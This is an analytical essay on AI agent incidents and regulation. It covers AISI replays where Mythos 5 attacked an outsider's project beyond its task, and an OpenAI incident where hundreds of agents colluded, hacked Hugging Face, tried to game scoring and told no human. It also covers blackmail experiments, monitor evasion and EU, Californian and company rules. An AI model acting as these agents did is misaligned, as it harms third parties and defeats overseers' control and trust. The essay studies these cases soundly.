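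A model that suspects its targets are fake has less reason to spare them, as when Mythos 5 called the maintainer a persona. But if it suspects that someone is judging its conduct, it has more reason to behave well, as Claude Opus 4 did when it said the blackmail scenario was a test. Both suspicions can be correct at once, which makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use. For example, GPT-6 Astra correctly said in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% rate may overstate what it would do on the real internet, though it still went beyond its instructions.

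A test that models can't recognise could separate training from test awareness, but such tests become harder to build as models improve. Reading a model's reasoning for signs of trouble may not be enough either. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's bad arguments made its actions look legitimate.

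AISI has responded by restricting the actions available to models as well as studying how they tend to behave. AISI (2026) says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. People can take this precaution without knowing what the model intended, but only in an environment they can close off, and most customers want agents that can use the internet.

### Lessons from ape language

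Some researchers think that this kind of work reads too much into what models do. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, compares research on AI "scheming" (covertly pursuing goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. Admirers took this as a new compound word, but she may have been naming two things she saw. The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped to show that another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, could form sentences. When Terrace's team studied the videos, they found that Nim had mostly copied his teachers' recent signs and strung signs together to get rewards.

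Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in the study of scheming. They argue that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe behaviour in terms suited to human minds, and often lack a clear hypothesis or a proper control condition. Reporting a model's "willingness" to blackmail, for example, already interprets the result. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the evidence should meet a higher standard, not that AI systems can't scheme.

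The criticism has some force against the blackmail experiment. An affair, a deadline and a threatened employee make up a familiar plot, and a system trained on human writing may continue it much as Nim copied his teachers. The control condition partly answers this criticism by showing that blackmail depended on what the model stood to lose. But blackmail is also a less likely continuation of a story without a threat, so the control can't fully rule out that the model was just continuing a familiar plot.

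The AISI replays do better by this standard. The researchers began with an anecdote, but then ran 225 replays for each model, varied one kind of information at a time and compared models from two companies. Their strongest evidence is a set of counts, which someone who dislikes the phrase "motivated reasoning" can accept and describe in other terms. The replays are still narrow because they all concern hacking challenges, where the task is to attack things. A model that has learned that such challenges are usually fictional may go wrong there in ways it wouldn't elsewhere.

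The comparison with apes is also limited, because Terrace asked whether Nim had language, and copying was a good reason to say no. Someone worried about AI agents wants to know what they will do, and a model that sends a blackmail message because it fits the plot has still sent it. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) makes this point about consciousness, arguing that the damage is the same whether it comes from malice or from an optimisation process. Fourie likewise treats the deception in the AISI test as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, without claiming that the model has a mind.

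The cause still matters for prevention. If a model blackmails people because a situation resembles a thriller, developers could train it on less dramatic responses, and it might rarely blackmail anyone in an ordinary office. If it blackmails people because it pursues its task by any means that work, unusual settings and new obstacles will keep producing new kinds of harm. The as-if reading is useful because it distinguishes these cases by what they predict. The AISI incident fits the second prediction better, because no familiar plot requires a hacker in a training exercise to seek out an unrelated hobbyist, and Mythos 5 changed its methods several times as each one failed.

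Brookings also holds that the real danger is AI that does exactly what people ask. This description only partly fits Mythos 5. The model pursued its assigned objective and usually stopped when the summary forbade the attack, which looks like obedience. But it exceeded the permitted scope of its task, and in three of 25 runs it continued despite the explicit prohibition.

### Would a general intelligence question its goals?

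A different sceptical argument is that these systems did harmful things, but that this does not show they had dangerous aims of their own. In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, an essay written with Nobel Suhendra, Archer (2026) argues that the idea of a rogue superintelligence contradicts itself, because it requires a system intelligent enough to handle anything the world presents but unable to notice when carrying out its instructions has become absurd.

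Archer and Suhendra start with a chess program, which doesn't have to assess whether a game is worth winning because its world contains only legal positions. In the real world, plans fail in ways that nobody foresaw, and a person whose plan keeps failing can ask whether the obstacle is technical or whether the plan made no sense to begin with. Archer and Suhendra regard this ability to step back as part of pursuing a goal in the real world, and they think language models lack it. They call the models "plot extenders", which continue from within whatever story their instructions began, and they don't expect a body or more tools to change this by itself. On their account, a model that appears to go rogue has reached the limit of its general intelligence.

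Mythos 5 could almost have been their example. Each time it met an obstacle, it looked for another way to carry on. It seems never to have concluded that the exercise had gone wrong if it required deceiving a stranger. An experienced human tester would probably have stopped and emailed the organisers.

The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, is a direct reply. A system can be very good at questioning its plans while judging them all by one fixed standard. A skilled fraudster, for instance, may revise a scheme many times, drop false assumptions and fully understand what the victims will suffer, without becoming honest. Archer and Suhendra could answer that people can at least question their aims, even if many don't. But then general intelligence guarantees only the ability to reflect, and safety depends on whether the system uses that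 ability and on what it cares about when it does.

The replays also suggest that Mythos 5 had more of the relevant ability than the essay allows. When the researchers asked, it could say that the attack would harm a real person and lay outside the test, but it failed to let that judgement guide its work. Archer and Suhendra might reply that a model shows an openness to the world only if it raises the question itself. This is a fair distinction, but some models did so. In the simulated challenges, Opus 5 repeatedly rejected attacks on outsiders because they were beyond the scope of the task, although no one had prompted it to think about this.

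Whether reflection comes with generality is partly an empirical question. If it does, more capable models should question bad plans more often, even without being trained to do so. The evidence from AISI's tests is mixed. Unsanctioned attacks became more common as ability grew, up to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Such attacks were then rare in Anthropic's later models, perhaps because those models reflect more, because Anthropic trained them to avoid this particular mistake, or because they suspected they were being watched.

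## The Hugging Face incident: what persistence and cooperation added to ability

A single agent attacked the software project in the AI Security Institute's test, but in the same month, July 2026, hundreds of agents at OpenAI acted together. The company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking challenges, and many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them contacted one another without permission, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to distort the scoring of their work, and no person had told them to do any of this.

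Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. They counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged in less than a week (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

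### Two models of similar size

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as "comparable in scale" to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells. In its technical report, OpenAI says it had trained the model to be highly persistent and to collaborate with other agents. If two models have similar abilities but different tendencies, comparing them might show what the tendencies contribute.

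According to Wijk and colleagues, the research model supplied about 95% of the agents in the attack and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%, a ratio of 19 to one. The rate at which each model's agents joined also depends on how many OpenAI launched. The research model's agents were 19 times as likely to join if OpenAI launched equal numbers with each model, but equally likely if it launched 19 times as many with the research model. The published reports say only that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, and OpenAI withheld some quantities, so outsiders can't calculate the rates.

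Among agents that had already found the others, those running on the more persistent research model seem to have joined the attack about twice as often as those running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators had records of 1,074 such agents for the research model and 122 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95% of the 700 attackers ran on the research model, that is 665 agents, or about 62% of its agents in the records. The other 35 are about 29% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a rough estimate from rounded figures, and the two groups may have differed in when they arrived or how long OpenAI let them run.

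Even an exact figure would not isolate the effect of persistence, because the research model had also learned to collaborate, and OpenAI trained it during a period when agents were already contacting one another without permission. Its abilities may also have differed. When OpenAI first disclosed its role, it called the model "even more capable" than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Two models of the same scale, which usually means size or the computing power used in training, can differ in ability.

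Changing a model's surroundings is a better test, because the model stays the same. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use, instead of the sparser research set-up. The word "could" suggests that 100-fold was among the larger reductions. The customer software may also have limited the actions open to the model, so the instructions may not account for the whole fall. Still, the way people deploy a model that is able to break into a system can make it far more or less likely to try.

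A 100-fold reduction is less comforting when many agents run at once. If 5% of 20,000 agents would otherwise try to compromise infrastructure, the reduction cuts their number from 1,000 to ten. That is a much smaller problem for the company if the ten work alone, but ten may be enough if they can recruit others. In July, one agent's request for help started the main exchange of messages, and 53 agents had posted within three hours. The same instructions would presumably make the other agents less willing to follow, but OpenAI's figure measures a model's propensity, not what a group would do.

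### Persistence without a stopping point

Persistence is the tendency to keep working at a task when attempts fail. Models often had too little of it in the block-stacking tests, while the agents in July had too much.

Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They kept going because they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scoring would also check whether they had reached the answer in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this check. But OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could already have passed, and none of their later work, including the attack, could improve their scores.

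The incident is hard to describe as ability running out of control, because the agents were capable enough to break into another company but spent days on a problem that did not exist. Their persistence made the consequences of this mistake worse. An agent that gave up easily would have submitted its answer or reported that the task was impossible, without harming anyone.

The tasks mattered a great deal, because agents that could finish their work had little reason to look for help. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI reports that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

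Some of the tasks that models had "solved" may also have been impossible to solve as intended. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs can't be attacked in the intended way. If the same proportion holds for the tasks, at least 269 are impossible as intended, about 70 more than the number never solved. Models must then have received credit for those 70 by reaching the right answer in some other way.

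OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to contact the others when they were allowed more reasoning. This could mean that long effort changes how an agent behaves, for example by making it readier to break rules as its other options run out. But persistence could also produce this pattern by giving the agent more opportunities, even if its tendency to break rules stayed the same. Suppose a stuck agent has a constant 1% chance each hour of trying something out of bounds. The chance that it has done so at least once is about 5% after five hours and 63% after 100 hours.

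OpenAI's planned remedy is to reward models for recognising a broken task and either asking about it or stopping. If this works, it will change the models' propensities without changing their abilities. It may be difficult to get right, because customers want agents that keep trying, and an agent, like a mathematician or programmer, often can't tell an impossible task from a very hard one.

On the capacity-centred view, persistence is part of what makes a system useful to an attacker. A criminal with a group of persistent agents would supply the goal and would not want them to stop. OpenAI warns in its technical report that attackers will build such groups on purpose, and that these will be more sophisticated than the one that formed by accident. This danger does not depend on agents acting against anyone's instructions.

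### The reasons agents gave

The investigators looked at the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour and had an AI system label the reasons each one gave. An agent could give several. The table leaves out one technical reason, which 25 agents gave.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how their work would be scored | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
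| Gaining access that many agents could use | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The third row is close to what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Agents with different tasks sought the same kind of resource because it might help with almost any task. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful. OpenAI quotes one agent that noticed how far it had moved from its assignment: "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary."

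These counts need some caution because the AI system that labelled the reasons, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. They had no time to check the labels in detail, and they could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them, though they saw no sign of it. A model's written reasoning may also differ from whatever caused its behaviour.

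The evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their task is firmer, because the investigators quote it. One agent noted that attacking outside infrastructure was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." On the day of the main attack, more than 90% of 533 agents that had been in contact for some time took part. Participation rose from about 20% after one agent showed that the approach worked.

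Some agents refused. According to OpenAI, one wrote that others were doing something "clearly unethical" and that it would not do the same. A few acted to stop the transfer of private data. Others objected only to particular steps. One agent wanted to send a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access, but worried that this might be manipulative and asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the email and the first obeyed, but the group continued to break into a company's servers. Many agents did step back from their instructions, though usually only for a moment, which doesn't fit well with Archer and Suhendra's claim that such systems can't.

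None of the agents told a human. In about 1,300 records, Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered it. One agent decided that reporting a security problem was not its task, and another thought there was no one to tell. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover these tests, although the company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

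The 90% figure is weak evidence of how an average agent would behave. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, the 1,200 agents that made contact were at most 6% of those launched. Agents that were stuck and had plenty of time left were overrepresented among them, so the group was in effect selected for persistence before anyone proposed an attack.

### How agents took on one another's goals

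OpenAI describes one case in which an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure because its task concerned something else. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

The second agent had no authority to give permission. But OpenAI had trained some of its models to work in teams, where a message from another agent is often a legitimate request, and OpenAI thinks the unauthorised cooperation began as a generalisation from this training. If so, the first agent obeyed the wrong party. A system can therefore do something its owners never wanted by adopting a goal from a message, without having formed one of its own.

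Agents also took risks for one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks but would give the others useful information. One agent with a lot of time left hesitated because ending its run early would forfeit its chance of success. Others urged it on, and it concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent promised to run such an experiment but then tried to delay, and a third pressed it to keep its word, arguing that the result would "save hundreds".

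A weak concern for others would be enough to explain this, even though it looks like strong loyalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 2% chance of passing its own task, and that an experiment would raise the chances of 300 other agents by one percentage point each. By running the experiment, the agent would lose 0.02 expected passes and the group would gain 3. An agent that cared about the others' success only a hundredth as much as its own would value that gain at 0.03, more than its own loss, and would go ahead. Many of the volunteers believed their own tasks were already lost. An agent that thought it still had a good chance might decide differently, and one did. It had proposed a kind of experiment that others then carried out, but dropped its own version when it judged the risk to its task too high.

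The more agents stood to benefit, the less each volunteer needed to care about any one of them. The number of beneficiaries thus compensated for weak motives, as great capability does in Carlsmith's argument.

### Was the group an agent?

Christian List counts firms and courts as agents, and by the same standard the group that formed in July has a good claim to being an agent too. Its members kept shared records of what they had found. They had a common aim, to find a general way to make the scoring accept their answers, and they divided up the work and acted on it.

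Some of this organisation outlasted individual members. The agent that started the main exchange was running short of time when another agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became the group's main organiser for a while. During its active periods, the second agent wrote roughly a tenth of all assignments. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

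In Carlsmith's imaginary company, people had connected the four programs on purpose. OpenAI's agents had different tasks, and OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. The agents still divided the work themselves and developed rules about which agent was in charge of a job and when the others should wait.

The agents often broke these rules. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and proceeded when none came. Others ignored requests to pause or overwrote one another's work. OpenAI concludes that the group "was not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Early on 12 July, a large number of agents stopped at the same time, for reasons the investigators could not establish. The eleven agents that an AI analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were all gone by then or soon after, and activity dropped sharply. The group may have been less able than most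 companies to survive the loss of its managers. However, the attack had also produced little of use for the agents' purpose, so activity might have dropped anyway.

Treating the group as an agent still helps to predict some of what happened. An observer who assumed that the agents had a common aim, rather than that each cared only about its own task, would have expected one to end its run early for the others, or to write up its discoveries just before its time ran out. This means treating the group as if it were an agent, which doesn't require it to have a group mind. The common aim doesn't explain the refusals or the quarrels, however. On Dung's dimensions, the group scored high for efficacy and fairly high for goal-directedness over several days, but its planning was often poor.

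Cooperation's contribution to what the agents could do is harder to judge. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, partly because certain experiments needed an agent willing to fail. But the group never achieved its main aim during the period studied, and the researchers could not tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction. On the capacity-centred view, this uncertainty is a problem because a company that tests agents one at a time may underestimate what they can do together.

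The incident also weakens the reassuring argument that inconsistent systems would struggle to work together. These agents started with different tasks and behaved inconsistently, yet once they could communicate, hundreds of them turned to the same target within hours. This was probably easier because they ran on the same model. The investigators noticed that agents often understood messages too terse for an outsider to follow.

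The group also seems to have had no member responsible for asking whether the whole effort should stop. An agent that continues because its "peers" are "doing it" resembles a bystander in a crowd who assumes that someone else has judged the situation. The agents could veto one another's proposals, and some worried agents raised their concerns with the group, which they regarded as a reasonable authority. A model might bring a sense of responsibility to a group that nobody planned, but it would have to learn that responsibility in training.

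### Competing explanations

OpenAI attributes the incident to four patterns: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It supports this with a review of earlier training. In one task, an agent had to give a social-media post a particular time but had no permitted way to set it. The agent gave itself extra access to the computer, changed the time and earned its reward. Such behaviour and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model.

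The investigators from METR and Redwood could not have supplied this evidence about how the behaviour developed. OpenAI had set the dates, and the two sides had agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity in the exchange, and they could not run the research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

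That last restriction rules out an informative experiment. Researchers could have applied the test for intention that Ward and colleagues propose by telling the agents that the scoring would accept their answers. If the agents were attacking Hugging Face to learn about the scoring, they should then have stopped. If they had carried on, some other aim, such as gathering resources, would have been the better explanation. The exact instructions would also help. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the prompt, though the independent investigators say it clearly told the agents to use only the intended method.

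In Bengio's more general account, models absorb patterns of pursuing goals from the human text they imitate, and reinforcement learning then favours whatever earns reward. On this account, agents cooperate whenever their goals overlap, because each does better with the others' help, and this can happen without a special defect in one model or test. Bengio expects such behaviour to become more severe as systems grow more capable, unless developers change the principles they use to train them.

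Reward-seeking explains the exchange of information well, since most agents could hope to get something back. It is a weaker explanation for the agents that ended their own runs, since they could gain nothing afterwards. Those agents might have been imitating the loyalty and sacrifice that people often write about, or their training might have rewarded teams for joint success. But imitation can explain almost any behavior, because people have written about so much, and it would be a more convincing explanation if it predicted when agents will put the group first.

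In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody argues that calling the agents "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. He has a good case. The word suggests that the agents abandoned their purpose, when they were pursuing a passing score with far too much determination. It also draws attention away from the people who set impossible tasks, switched off safeguards and left the tests unmonitored. An OpenAI team had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the attack.

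However, avoiding the word leaves most of the problem in place, because a neutral description of the facts is still alarming. The agents acted outside their permissions, many of them recorded that they were doing so, and no person had chosen the target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first understood the incident mainly as a security issue, and later as a case of models turning to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

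The choice between OpenAI's account and Bengio's affects what should happen next. If four identifiable patterns caused the incident, developers can train against each of them, as OpenAI is now doing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this is too narrow, and complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the company wrongly regards the problem as "mostly prosaic". Future models could provide some evidence. Suppose OpenAI trains a model to stop at impossible tasks and to distrust instructions from other agents. OpenAI's account will look better if the model also stays within bounds when it meets a kind of difficulty that its training did not cover, while Bengio's will look better if the model goes wrong in a new way.

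## What laws and company policies measure: computing power, dangerous abilities or autonomy

Lawmakers have had to write rules for AI before anyone has settled why agents misbehave, and most of those rules concern what models can do. The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, "according to their capabilities", in the words of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Company safety policies are also mostly based on capabilities.

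### The case for measuring ability

Abilities are easier to test than motives. If a model breaks into a test network, it can do so, whatever its motives. Good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of a model's motives, because the model may have recognised the test, as some newer models in AISI's replays may have done. Ability tests can also mislead, since a model may hold back or fail because of a poor scaffold. But testers can then give it better tools, more attempts and extra training on the task, while they have no equally direct way to bring out a hidden motive.

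People can also misuse a system that has no goals. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a survey of AI dangers, note that the system then "may function exactly as designed" while a person's intent creates the risk. Making a model more obedient can increase this risk, because it will also follow a criminal's instructions more reliably.

Finally, an ability limits the worst that any tendency can do. If p(a) is the probability that a system takes action a, and h(a) is the harm that action causes, then

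$$\sum_a p(a)\,h(a) \;\le\; \max_a h(a)$$

The left side is the expected harm, which depends on what the system tends to do. The right side is the harm from the worst thing it can do. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of leaking a file, which costs $10,000, and a 0.1% chance of shutting down a hospital's network, which costs $10 million. The expected harm is $100 + $10,000, or $10,100. If new instructions make the shutdown 100 times as likely, the expected harm rises to about $1 million. OpenAI found changes of that size when it tested a model with different instructions and software. But new instructions can't raise the expected harm above $10 million unless they also give the agent new abilities or more freedom to act.

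This is a strong argument for leaving weak models alone. It is less useful for strong ones, because knowing the limit of the harm a model could do reassures no one if a disaster falls within that limit. Claude Mythos 5 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, are both good at hacking, but only Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders in AISI's simulated challenges. Tests of ability are therefore good at identifying models that need scrutiny, but they can't show which of those models are safe to use.

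### What 10^25 operations means

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It defines this as a large-scale risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two numbers.

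If all eight billion people on Earth did one such sum every second, they would need about 40 million years. A data centre is faster. Suppose it has 10,000 chips and each completes 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, a realistic rate for chips of the early 2020s. The training then takes

$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4} \times 4 \times 10^{14}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds, or about 29 days.}$$

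Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, though the extra text may improve the model only modestly.

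The main appeal of this number is that a regulator can check it before anyone has tested the model. But it measures ability only indirectly. Better training methods can produce a more capable model with less computation, and the training total leaves out the computation a finished model uses to reason about a question. The number is also the same whether the model will answer questions or run a company's accounts.

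The Act allows for some of these errors. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite passing the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. A fixed threshold still fits awkwardly with a definition that changes with the most advanced models. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). The Digital Omnibus, the first set of amendments to the Act, took effect in July and left the threshold at 10^25.

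### Where European law mentions autonomy

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and to work out its outputs from its inputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives". Both the answerer and the trader from the opening example would qualify. The definition does not require a particular level of autonomy or attach extra duties to higher levels.

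Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. One item covers tests of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy" and the tools it can use. The Act treats autonomy as evidence of capability, although the same model can be more or less autonomous depending on how people deploy it. Another item is reach, which the Commission presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered businesses in the Union have access to the model.

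The Digital Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act, but only in a list of technology codes. Organisations applying to assess high-risk systems use these codes to say which kinds they want to assess. The entry creates no separate limit on agents.

Propensity is more prominent in the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The code requires companies to assess four risks, including loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The propensities it lists for companies to consider include lawlessness, resisting changes to goals and colluding with other AI systems, which cover much of what OpenAI's agents did a year later. But when companies define the levels of risk that call for stronger safeguards, they must use capabilities, while propensities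 are optional.

Another gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face therefore appears to fall outside the rules, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The Commission can still question companies. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

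### California's approach

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, also starts from computing power but gives more weight to what a model does.

| | EU rules | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Size of company | Does not affect the threshold | The heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
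| Agency | The code includes loss of control and propensities | "Catastrophic risk" includes a model evading control, or committing certain harmful acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Models in internal use | The definition leaves out research models before release | Large developers must report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use |

The harmful acts in SB 53 are cyberattacks and conduct that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This is a legal version of as-if intention, because it lets the law describe a machine's conduct without deciding whether the machine has a mind. But a killing is usually murder only if the killer had a particular state of mind, so someone applying the law may still have to decide what a human who behaved like the model would have intended. A behavioural test such as the one Ward and colleagues propose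 could help with that decision.

The law is also aimed at catastrophic risks, which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on the volunteer's software project in AISI's test fell far below that threshold, although it was good evidence of a dangerous tendency.

### Company thresholds

AI companies have their own policies, which call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. The table compares the lower thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025. Companies revise these documents often.

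| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and use weapons of mass destruction | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to expected severe harm |
| Cyber | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | No formal threshold | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add to expected severe harm |
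| AI research | Is worth as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Has sped up AI progress well beyond its historical rate |

The biology thresholds concern a model's ability to help someone who already has a harmful goal. The AI research thresholds depend more on how much work a model can do by itself, which is close to autonomy but still an ability. None of the thresholds in the table depends on what a model tends to do. Google DeepMind also has exploratory levels for a model that might undermine human control, but these too depend on whether the model can reason well enough to get around basic oversight, not on whether it is inclined to do so.

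It can be hard to tell whether a model has reached a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached the biology threshold. Researchers have to observe novices using a model to find out how much it helps them.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues did this in the summer of 2025 for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no language models. The other could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off.

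The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

| Result | Internet only | Internet and language models |
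|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the first result is compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase, which would raise it to about 17% if the true rate without a model is 6.6%. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, so the models probably helped somewhat.

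The trial is good evidence that written tests can overstate how much a model helps a novice. Leading models had outperformed experts on some biology tests, but in the DNA task they often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. Participants with and without access to the models named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with access came to think less of the models, and those without became more convinced that the models would have helped them.

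However, the trial tested mid-2025 models, and those of late 2026 are much more capable. Its results also may not apply to trained biologists, who might know when a suggestion is wrong and have the practical skill to use a right one. For the capacity-centred view, this means that the ability that matters for misuse is what a person and a model can do together.

### Levels of autonomy

Other researchers would base limits on how much control people give up. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks systems by how much of a program's operation the model controls.

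| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs; the program only displays its answer |
| Router | Which of several paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

They examined how rising autonomy affects 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow, since an agent that needs less guidance is more helpful. But mistakes build on one another over many steps, and an agent with wide access can combine individually safe actions into something harmful. At the first four levels, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block contact with outsiders. Security is worst at the last level, where the agent writes its own code and can get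 round that block in a way nobody foresaw.

Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify these risks, and recommend semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. They describe a false alarm in about 1980, when computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. The faulty computers had almost no agency, so the example mainly shows the value of having a person between a warning and an irreversible action, regardless of who or what wrote the code.

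The levels also leave out what is at stake. A router that chooses between "wait" and "launch" would rank near the bottom of the scale, while a program that writes and runs code on a sealed computer would rank at the top. Any law that adopted the scale would also have to account for what the system can affect.

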